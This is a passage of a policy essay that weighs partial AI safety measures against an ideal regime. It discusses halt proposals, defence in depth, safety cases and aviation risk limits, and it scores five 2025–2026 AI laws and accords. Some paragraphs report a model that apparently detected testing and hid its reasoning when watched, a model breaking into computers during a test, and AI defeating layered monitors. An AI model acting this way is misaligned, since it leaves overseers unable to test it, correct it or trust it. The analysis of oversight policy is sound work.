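A reporting office that can demand test results will find more problems than one that can't, but it may still do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. This is the hardest case for the problem-solving view. A reformer who repairs one failure after another assumes that each repair makes people somewhat safer. But if preventing the catastrophe takes 8 points of protection, all three of the legislator's bills fall short, and she could replace R with A, and later A with L, without saving anyone from the catastrophe.

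If the water is going to rise 5 metres, a 4-metre dyke protects a town hardly better than a 3-metre one. Whether partial AI regulation is like this depends on how the catastrophe would happen, and people who work on AI safety disagree about that.

### The case for a halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are the best-known defenders of the view that only a complete regime can prevent catastrophe. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone will die. The book's website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which defines superintelligence as AI that thinks so much better than people that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

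Part of their argument is that nobody could learn from a failure. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME in 2023 that people who get superhuman AI wrong on the first try will not be alive to try again. People can learn something from smaller accidents, but he doubts anyone is ready to get the critical attempt right.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think that a single developer building superintelligence would be enough to cause catastrophe. The notes to their draft treaty compare it with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which probably limited the number of nuclear states, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired the bomb. That partial success was valuable because each additional nuclear state adds some danger. But they consider even one superintelligence built outside their treaty comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange. If they are right, a regime that stops nine out of ten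 developers would still fail. They therefore want an international ban on large training runs, with monitoring and enforcement that would also work against countries that don't believe in the danger, as *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* (If Anyone Builds It) explains.

They advise governments not to take smaller steps first, because they think the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late. Some of their colleagues at MIRI are working on smaller steps anyway, in case those help. The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* reports that Yudkowsky told the *New York Times* that anything short of an effective treaty would be a "sad little consolation prize". Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* similarly argues that testing models before release and controlling exports "fall far short",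 because they treat AI as a weapon that people control.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know where the danger begins. Their draft bans work that materially advances towards superintelligence because nobody knows how much more progress would produce it. They call their numerical limits guesses, and the draft lets people keep twice as many unmonitored chips as the book describes as clearly safe.

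The draft describes one arrangement that its drafters think would be enough, not an ideal regime, and they expect diplomats and experts to rewrite it. A supporter could vote for it while believing some other arrangement would be just as safe and less burdensome.

### Why others expect each safeguard to help

Others think that risk falls gradually as safeguards are added. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* calls this approach defence in depth. The company contains models during research, tests and monitors them when its staff use them, and adds protections against misuse when it releases them. If one safeguard fails, the others should limit the harm.

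If three safeguards each stop 80% of dangerous actions and fail independently, only 0.8% of them get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Removing one safeguard would raise this to 4%, so each is valuable even though none stops every dangerous action.

The benefit of layering safeguards depends heavily on whether they fail independently. If 5% of dangerous actions come from a model that has found a way around all three safeguards, about 5.8% get through, roughly seven times as many as if the failures were independent. A superintelligent system might be very good at this, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares are unimpressed by layers. The gradual view is more convincing about misuse by people. Some would-be attackers are incompetent or easily discouraged, so a safeguard that stops half of them probably prevents some attacks, even though it could be nearly useless against a system that is smarter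 than everyone guarding it.

Partial measures can also give people more time to find a lasting solution. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% a year and a partial regime halves it. Over ten years the total risk falls from about 65% to 40%, which is a large gain if researchers or diplomats find a lasting solution by then. Over fifty years it falls only from 99.5% to 92%. So someone who thinks only a complete regime will work in the end can still value a partial one if it makes catastrophe less likely while people prepare the complete one.

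The computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks people could use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, and so keep misaligned ones (those pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) too weak to endanger the world. The blogger thezvi writes in *Being Against Handoverism* that this plan would need a cap on the speed of AI progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. If so, Barak and the supporters of a halt agree that safeguards alone won't be enough, but disagree about how much restraint is also needed.

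The writer Scott Alexander makes a different argument for partial measures. According to thezvi's summary in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander thinks a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, so much of humanity's hope lies in what people do without one. He worries that telling safety-minded companies to stop regardless of what their rivals do would sacrifice that hope for a slightly better chance of a pause.

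Whether Alexander is right can depend on how likely people are to survive without a pause. Suppose, for illustration, that people have a 90% chance of surviving if there is a pause and 40% if there isn't, and the chance of a pause is 10%. Their overall chance is 45%. A campaign for companies to stop raises the chance of a pause to 15%, but lowers the chance of surviving without one by a tenth, to 36%. The overall chance falls slightly, to 44.1%. But if people had only a 5% chance without a pause before the campaign, the same campaign would raise their overall chance from 13.5% to 17.3%. This fits Alexander's diagnosis, in thezvi's summary, that the campaign makes sense only for someone who is very pessimistic about what companies can achieve without a pause. Thezvi rejects Alexander's argument and thinks people need an extremely good reason to go on building something that might kill everyone.

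### What a small step is worth when nobody knows the threshold

Even if safety has a sharp threshold, small steps can be valuable as long as nobody knows where that threshold is. A town that can't predict the height of the flood has a reason to raise its dyke from 3 metres to 4, since the water might rise to 3.5.

Let *s* be the strength of a regime on a scale from 0 to 100, and *t* the threshold. The regime prevents the catastrophe only if *s* is at least *t*. Moving from *s* to a greater strength *s*′ makes the difference only if *t* lies between them, so

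direct value = P(*s* < *t* ≤ *s*′) × *H*,

where P is a probability and *H* is the harm that people avoid if the catastrophe doesn't happen. If *t* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, a move from 20 to 30 has a direct value of a tenth of *H*. If *H* is a billion lives, that is 100 million lives on average, although in nine cases out of ten the move makes no difference.

Now suppose the legislator knows that *t* is 80. The move from 20 to 30 has no direct value, but it can still matter by affecting what the legislature does next. If it raises the chance of reaching 80 in time from 10% to 14%, it is worth 4% of *H*. A rival measure that lowers the chance to 7% reduces expected value by 3% of *H*, even if it looks stronger when it passes.

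To see how the two effects combine, suppose R is already law and the country stands at 20. Public inspectors, who unlike the earlier ones don't improve with practice, would raise it to 30, and private auditors would raise it to 40. The audit firms would lobby against anything stronger, while the inspectors would argue for it. Suppose also that the legislature has a chance to reach 80 before the danger arrives, and that if it doesn't, the country stays at 30 or 40, depending on which measure it chose.

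| | No new measure | Public inspectors | Private auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength after the vote | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Chance of later reaching 80 | 10% | 14% | 7% |
| Chance of preventing catastrophe if *t* is 80 | 10% | 14% | 7% |
| Chance of preventing catastrophe if *t* is equally likely to be anywhere | 26% | 37% | 43% |

The inspectors' 37% comes from a 14% chance of ending at 80, which is enough for 80% of the possible thresholds, and an 86% chance of staying at 30, which is enough for 30% of them. The auditors do better if the threshold could be anywhere, but the inspectors do better if it is 80. If the legislator is unsure which of these is true, she should choose the inspectors when she thinks there is more than about a 45% chance that the threshold is 80.

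Two legislators who want the same thing can therefore rank these measures in opposite orders because they disagree about how much regulation is needed to prevent catastrophe. Much of the dispute between supporters of a halt and their critics can be described this way. Yudkowsky and Soares think the level needed is very high and that little time remains to reach it, so for them a measure's value depends almost entirely on whether it leads to a treaty. Someone who thinks moderate safeguards might be enough will care more about a measure's immediate effects.

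Some people in the AI industry support measures mainly for what they make possible later. The open letter that thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* had 1,224 signatories from frontier AI companies when he wrote. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development, but doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, similarly recommend "low-regret" steps that would prepare the United States to slow automated AI research if it proves dangerous, and would do little harm if it doesn't. The ability to slow down prevents nothing unless governments use it, so its value depends on how likely they are to need it and then use it.

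A defender of ideals can object that the legislator can't estimate her chance of reaching 80 without some idea of what a regime at 80 would look like. This seems right, because she can't tell whether inspectors lead towards a strong enough regime unless she can describe at least one. But that regime only has to be sufficient, and she can leave open whether a better one exists. This is much less than an ideal, though more than the problem-solving view usually asks for. She could study every late incident report of the past year and still have no idea where the threshold was.

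### How aviation regulators set a limit

Regulators in other industries have long decided how much risk to accept without describing an ideal. For example, European and American guidance for certifying large aircraft allows a system failure that would destroy the aircraft only if its chance is no more than about one in a billion per flight hour.

The European guidance derives the number from past accident rates. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, and divided that rate equally among them.

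The assumption of a hundred was arbitrary, and someone could argue that the old accident rate was already too high, but nobody had to agree on the ideal aircraft, airline or aviation authority. A manufacturer can meet the limit with any design that is reliable enough, including one the regulators never imagined.

Such a limit, unlike a safety threshold, is a decision about how much risk to accept. A legislator can work out how strong a regime she needs from the limit and what she believes about the threshold. If she will accept at most a 5% chance of catastrophe and thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, she needs a regime with a strength of 95. If she is sure that the threshold is 80, a strength of 80 is enough.

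### Safety cases for frontier AI

Engineers in several industries use a safety case to show that they have met a limit. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer has to give the regulator evidence instead of waiting for the regulator to find a fault. This would avoid the problem EPA had with existing chemicals under TSCA.

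In September 2026 OpenAI proposed something similar for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* recommends structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The documentation would cover how developers train the model to behave as intended, contain it and monitor it. The guidelines don't cover deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out.

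The procedure makes it harder for a team to approve its own work. Another employee looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. According to 卜's Chinese report on the guidelines, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, auditors get enough access to check the argument. A legislator could borrow parts of this procedure for A, for instance by requiring companies to give the dissent to their outside auditors.

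OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". They are a kind of ideal for how to argue that a training run is safe, but they don't settle which laws or agencies would govern AI best. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make these arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants a model's attempt to misbehave to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it.

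A safety case still needs a definition of "acceptably safe". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, which leaves someone to decide what is unacceptable. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Two reviewers could read the same evidence and disagree about whether the safeguards are sufficient, because one would tolerate a risk of one in a thousand and the other only one in a million.

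### Why a limit is harder to set for AI

AI regulators have no record of catastrophes comparable to the accident record that aviation regulators began with, and a long run without a catastrophe is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Someone relying only on experience would need about 3 million similar training runs without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the chance of one is below one in a million per run.

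Aircraft engineers can't wait for a billion flight hours either, so they calculate the risk from the failure rates of individual parts. If a system fails in one hour out of 100,000 and its backup fails independently in one hour out of 10,000, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. This works because engineers can measure how often each part fails, and because parts can't plan to fail together. With AI, nobody has a full list of the ways a catastrophe could happen, and a capable model might defeat a safeguard and its backup in the same way. OpenAI adds that new kinds of complexity emerge at each level of capability. Evidence about last year's model may therefore be a poor guide to next year's.

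Models can also behave differently during a test. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that researchers testing OpenAI's Astra found that it recognized about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning after they told it that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. Aviation regulators have never had to allow for this problem, because a wing bends the same amount whether or not an engineer is watching.

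OpenAI has since proposed limits on capability itself. In November 2026, its *People must remain in control of the future* called for evolving limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and for developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. The company wants the first threshold's test to focus on whether people can still monitor the models. A week earlier, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that developers should agree in advance on the improvements in monitoring that each threshold requires, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Starting with monitoring is sensible because regulators can test a monitor by planting dangerous actions for it to catch, just as inspectors could test a human reviewer.

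But the proposal gives no figure for any limit, and perplexity, the measure it favours, has problems. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely words. Pachocki accepts that different laboratories' figures are hard to compare, and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore comply with a perplexity limit while its models became much more dangerous. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

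Even with perfect measurements, people would have to decide how much risk to accept. A yearly chance of one in a million of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people alive amounts to 8,000 deaths a year on average, without counting anyone who would have been born later. Nobody can opt out of that risk the way a passenger can refuse to fly. OpenAI says that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, and society must surely also decide how much risk is acceptable. Two legislators could share the same picture of the ideal AI regime and still disagree about the acceptable risk by a factor of a thousand.

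## Ranking five actual AI measures with and without an ideal

Actual AI measures combine reports, audits and penalties, and much of their effect depends on their definitions and starting dates. They are a harder test than R, A and L of whether a legislator can rank measures without a picture of the ideal regime.

By December 2026 she had at least five measures to choose from: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, the part of the EU's AI Act that covers the most capable general-purpose models, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of promises by six companies. If her country has no AI safety law and she can copy one of the five, the comparison is fair in Ingham and Wiens's sense, because all five would apply to the same companies and rely on the same officials.

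### What the five measures require

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of its duties fall on large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA's database of AI laws, requires a large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework. The developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also publish a report with each new model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risks it has found in its own use of its models. The framework must describe the developer's approach to outside assessment, but a developer that uses no outside assessors can comply by saying so.

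Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Three of the four kinds of critical incident involve harm that has already happened. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company whose model broke into strangers' computers during a test, as Anthropic's did, would probably not have to report the break-in if nobody was hurt and the damage was modest.

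This gap was partly deliberate. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The law took effect at the start of 2026, and the attorney general enforces it. It also protects whistleblowers (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025).

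The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states. New York modelled the final version of its RAISE Act on SB 53. The New York State Senate's text of that version repeats California's statement that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026.

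MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) lists a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and an exemption for academic research among the RAISE Act's provisions, but no outside audits or whistleblower protections. Large developers must file disclosure statements and pay fees to cover the cost of oversight. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (BillTrack50, 2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) explains that a new state office can make rules under the Act. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

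Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026, follows the same template and adds an audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes its definitions and thresholds as close to those of the other two states, with stronger duties to let employees raise concerns inside the company. Developers have 72 hours to report critical incidents to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

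Each large developer must also hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this a compliance audit, which suggests that the auditor checks whether a company follows the law and its own framework. A company with an undemanding framework might pass easily. The law also sets rules for the auditor's access and for publishing the results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The penalties match New York's. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later, as does the framework duty, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026).

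The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold and no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of the American figure. Developers of such models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect them against theft, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties began in August 2025 and the Commission could impose fines from August 2026, though developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, that is $300 million, 300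 times the maximum fine in California.

The White House Accord is a one-page document that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its four layers: internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of the company's board that receives reports from both. Some of the wording is quite specific, such as the promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

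But the Accord is voluntary and has no penalties. It doesn't specify a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can pick its own. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. This is a good question, although her firm sells such assessments.

### Scoring them on six criteria

The legislator needs a standard before she can rank the measures. Suppose she uses six criteria, including two she has used before, independent verification and low burden. The other four are coverage, enforceability, how much useful information regulators receive, and how easily officials can revise the rules as AI changes. Coverage is how many of the dangerous developers and activities a measure reaches, and enforceability is what happens to a company that breaks the rules. She scores each measure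 from 0 to 4 on each criterion, where 4 is best, so a measure that imposes little burden scores high on low burden. The scores assume that all of a measure's provisions have taken effect.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU | Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 2: above 10²⁶ operations, most duties only above $500m revenue | 2: similar, with academic research exempt | 2: similar thresholds | 3: above 10²⁵ operations, no revenue test, but less on internal use | 1: six companies |
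| Independent verification | 1: companies describe their approach to outside assessment | 1: no audits | 3: yearly independent audit | 2: Commission may evaluate models, but no yearly audit | 2: outside auditor, but no common method |
| Enforceability | 2: up to $1m per violation | 2: up to $1m, then $3m | 2: up to $1m, then $3m | 4: up to 3% of turnover, and withdrawal of models | 0: voluntary |
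| Information for regulators | 2: incidents within 15 days, whistleblower protections | 2: incidents within 72 hours, no whistleblower protections | 3: incidents within 72 hours, internal whistleblower channels, audit results | 3: serious incidents, documents on demand | 0: companies owe regulators nothing |
| Ease of revision | 2: yearly official advice, but the legislature decides | 3: a state office can make rules | 2: close to California's model | 3: Commission can change the threshold | 1: companies set the standards |
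| Low burden | 3: reports and frameworks | 3: the same, plus modest fees | 2: adds a yearly audit | 1: more duties for more developers | 2: controls, auditors and a board committee |

The Accord's score for low burden assumes that companies keep their promises. If they ignored them, the Accord would cost them nothing, but no audits would take place. It would therefore be inconsistent to credit the Accord with both thorough audits and no costs.

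These scores are illustrative, and other standards are defensible. The six criteria mostly measure how a law operates and give little weight to what it makes companies do about the danger. A legislator who added a criterion for that would probably favour the EU, which requires developers to reduce systemic risks, over California, which mainly requires them to follow plans they wrote themselves.

She might also object to adding up the scores. An audit is worth less if nobody can act on its findings, so multiplying the verification score by the enforceability score could be more accurate. Under that method, the Accord's auditors would add nothing to its score.

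### Which pairs the scores settle

Among the ten pairs that the five measures form, the clearest result is that the Illinois measure dominates the Accord, because it is ahead on five criteria and level on burden. Companies are supposed to do similar work under both, but Illinois can fine those that don't, and its officials learn the results.

On these scores New York also dominates California, because it is ahead on ease of revision and level on everything else. This result could easily change, though, since the two states get the same score for information for different reasons. New York gets its incident reports five times as fast, while California protects employees who report dangers. If the legislator thinks whistleblowers are more useful than a short deadline, she might raise California's information score to 3, and then neither state would dominate.

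Four more pairs come close to dominance, meaning that one measure is ahead on at least two criteria and behind on only one, by a single point. California, New York and the EU each beat the Accord this way, and Illinois beats California. Illinois's audits improve verification and information, and their only disadvantage is the extra burden. If an audit cost $2 million a year, a figure chosen for illustration, it would take 0.4% of revenue from a company just above the $500 million threshold and a much smaller share from a bigger one. Someone could still prefer California's law, but only if they cared a lot about burden.

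The other four pairs depend on the weights. Suppose burden has a weight of *b* and every other criterion has a weight of 1. The totals are then:

- California: 9 + 3*b*
- New York: 10 + 3*b*
- Illinois: 12 + 2*b*
- EU: 15 + *b*
- Accord: 4 + 2*b*

The EU ranks above California and Illinois if *b* is below 3, and above New York if *b* is below 2.5. Illinois ranks above New York if *b* is below 2. A legislator who gives burden a weight of 1.5 or less can therefore rank all five without an ideal, with the EU first, followed by Illinois, New York, California and the Accord.

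### What nobody knows yet

Some of the scores are guesses about institutions with almost no track record. The Commission has the power to evaluate models, but it could not fine their developers until August 2026. If the Commission turned out to inspect models every year, the EU would deserve a 3 for verification. The EU would then match or beat Illinois on every criterion except burden, and their order, which now depends on how the criteria are weighted, would be close to settled.

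Illinois's score of 3 is just as uncertain. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audit as a move away from relying on companies' own documents, but no audit is required before 2028. If the auditors only check that the paperwork is complete, Illinois should drop to 2. According to Crowell & Moring, California has passed laws for validating AI auditors, so it may have better auditors than Illinois even though it doesn't require audits.

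The ranking also depends on when the rules take effect. If the legislator copied Illinois's delay along with its rules, her country would have incident reports in the first year but no audits, and probably no published frameworks. For that year she might score Illinois 0 for verification, 2 for information and 3 for low burden, bringing its total to 11 at equal weights. California's law would score 12. If she expects the most dangerous systems within a year, she should either choose California's law or remove the delay.

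The Accord could be better than it looks. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, and each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. The evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch models during training and talk to staff, and they might find much more than a yearly compliance audit would. But Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, Accenture partner for independent frontier AI evaluation* reports that the industry has no settled standards for such evaluators' access or reporting, and that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now. The Accord also doesn't require the other signatories to go as far.

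If they all did, and the Accord earned a 4 for verification, Illinois would still come close to dominating it. California would not, because a legislator who gave verification two and a half times as much weight as each of the other criteria would score the Accord at 14 and California at 13.5. To rank California against the Accord, she needs to know what the auditors are allowed to see and whether companies act on their findings.

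### Adding three ideals

Suppose three colleagues accept every score in the table but have different ideal regimes. The first wants a verified international halt to the development of superintelligence. The second wants licensed development, in which companies may train advanced models only with the state's permission and under its supervision. The third wants light, decentralised regulation with few rules, where companies are careful because courts make them pay for the harm they cause.

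Knowing only this much, the legislator has no reason to change her ranking. None of the five measures halts anything, requires a licence to train a model or makes companies pay their victims, so every measure scores zero if she counts the features it shares with the ideal. The third colleague's ideal relies on courts, and the Accord gives courts very little to enforce, though he might feel that it is the closest to his ideal because it is voluntary.

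The colleagues are also likely to weight the criteria differently. Suppose the supporter of a halt counts verification four times as heavily as anything else, because a halt would depend on it. The supporter of licences counts ease of revision three times, because she wants officials to be able to make new rules quickly. The supporter of liability counts burden four times. These weights give the following totals.

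| Measure | Equal weights | Halt: verification × 4 | Licences: revision × 3 | Liability: burden × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 12 | 15 | 16 | 21 |
| New York | 13 | 16 | 19 | 22 |
| Illinois | 14 | 23 | 18 | 20 |
| EU | 16 | 22 | 22 | 19 |
| Accord | 6 | 12 | 8 | 12 |

The supporter of a halt changes one pair by putting Illinois above the EU, and the supporter of licences changes one by putting New York above Illinois. The supporter of liability changes five, because he ranks New York and California above Illinois, and all three above the EU. The other five pairs stay the same, since every column ranks New York above California and puts the Accord last.

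These changes come from the weights, not the ideals. Someone who opposes a halt might distrust companies' reports as much as the supporter of a halt does, also count verification four times, and get the same ranking. And if the supporter kept her ideal but went back to equal weights, she would put the EU first again.

The supporter of liability is a clearer example of this, because his ideal could support quite different weights. People who sue a company need evidence that it was careless. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, whereas Illinois requires companies to publish audit results, which victims might use in court. He could therefore reasonably count information three times and burden four times. New York and Illinois would then tie at 26, and California and the EU at 25, so the same ideal that gave him a clear ranking would now give him almost none.

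### When colleagues expect different things

Predictions can also change a ranking, and an ideal seems to matter more here. New York's new office can make rules, and someone might expect it to grow into a licensing agency. Suppose everyone agrees there is a 30% chance of this. The supporter of licences thinks such an agency would be worth 5 extra points, so she adds 1.5 to New York's total (0.3 × 5). The supporter of liability thinks it would do as much harm, so he subtracts 1.5. At equal weights, she now scores New York at 14.5, above Illinois at 14. He scores it at 11.5, below California at 12, so they no longer agree even on the order of New York and California.

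They use the same table, weights and forecast, but they disagree about the thing their ideals describe. A defender of the target view could fairly attribute the result to the ideals this time.

The legislator should still ask each of them why. The supporter of licences may expect an agency to hire competent people and refuse dangerous applications, while her opponent may expect the largest companies to control it before long. Evidence about licensing agencies in other industries could change either prediction. Or he may accept her predictions but object to giving one agency so much power, in which case they disagree about a criterion that the table left out. Either way, someone with no ideal could make the same adjustment, since she only has to judge whether a licensing agency would make New York better or worse off.

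A colleague's ideal is still a useful clue to how he will vote. People who want a licensing agency usually expect it to work, and asking about someone's ideal is quicker than asking about all of his forecasts. But it can mislead. A supporter of licences might prefer Illinois's measure because he thinks New York's office is badly placed to issue them and would discredit licensing.

A supporter of a halt may reject the exercise and care mostly about which measure makes a treaty more likely. She might favour the Illinois measure because it would train people who can inspect AI companies, or oppose the Accord because it could lead voters to believe that the companies have the danger under control. Both reasons are predictions, and someone with a different ideal who shared them could rank the five measures in the same order.

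### Agreement without a shared ideal

The three colleagues can vote together more often than their ideals suggest. To compare the measures with doing nothing, the legislator can give the absence of any law a 4 for low burden and 0 for everything else. That is worth 4 points in the first three columns of totals and 16 in the last. Each of the four laws does better than this in every column, so all three colleagues would rather copy any one of them than have no law. (The supporter of liability would rather have nothing than the Accord, which on his weights costs more than it is worth.)

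The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. He introduced the idea in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), largely to explain how judges can agree on the result of a case while leaving their disagreement about the general theory behind it unresolved. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy in *Bridging the gap* (2021). They proposed that people who worry mainly about AI's current harms and people who worry mainly about its long-term dangers should work together on policies both have reason to support, without first settling which concern matters more.

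A yearly audit is a good candidate. The first colleague can support it because a halt would need inspectors, the second because it gives officials experience of supervising companies, and the third because published audits could help people who sue. None of them has to persuade the others. SB 53 had similar support. According to the State Assembly's analysis, its backers included labour groups, AI safety groups and Anthropic, which would have to comply with it. They probably did not share a picture of the ideal regime, and may not have agreed about which dangers are worst.

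The Accord is another example, though a weak one. Six competitors and a president agreed on four layers of controls but not on whether the law should require them. They wrote only that, as the technology changes, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

An agreement like this can fail when people have to choose the next step. Suppose the legislature copies Illinois, and a year later has time for one more bill. The first colleague wants to open the audits to foreign inspectors, as a step towards a treaty. The second wants to require companies to pass an audit before they train a new model. The third wants companies to publish their audits in full, so that anyone who has been harmed can use them. Each proposal builds on the same audit, and each could be unacceptable to the other two colleagues. The third opposes the second's bill because it in effect creates a licence,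 while the second fears that companies will hide problems from auditors if they have to publish the results.

Something similar happened at a public discussion of AI laws in Washington on 1 December 2026. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the panelists agreed that AI needs more oversight but disagreed about who should provide it and whether federal law should pre-empt state law. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, wanted states to keep their authority over matters such as deepfakes and fraud while the federal government deals with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Matt Schruers of the trade association CCIA wanted one national standard. Alan Butler of EPIC wanted Congress to match the strongest protections that any state has adopted.

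Trahan and Obernolte have the same difficulty with the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte has yet to accept the pre-emption change in Trahan's new version. He has also yet to accept a provision that, according to Lau and colleagues, would require disclosures and audits when companies use AI systems to build new ones with little human involvement.

People with different ideals can sometimes still cooperate by trading. Lau and colleagues also describe a plan from the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, that combines compulsory incident reports, government power to stop the deployment of catastrophically risky models, and liability rules. Supporters of licences and supporters of liability would each find something they want in it, so they could pass it as a package even if neither group would vote for the other's part alone.

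If no such trade is available, the legislator should be careful about counting on a second step. Before she copies Illinois, she can ask her colleagues what they would vote for next. If they would block one another's proposals, her country may have only yearly compliance audits for a long time, so she should score the law as if it were final. She might then hold out for stronger audits now, while all three still have a reason to vote for them.
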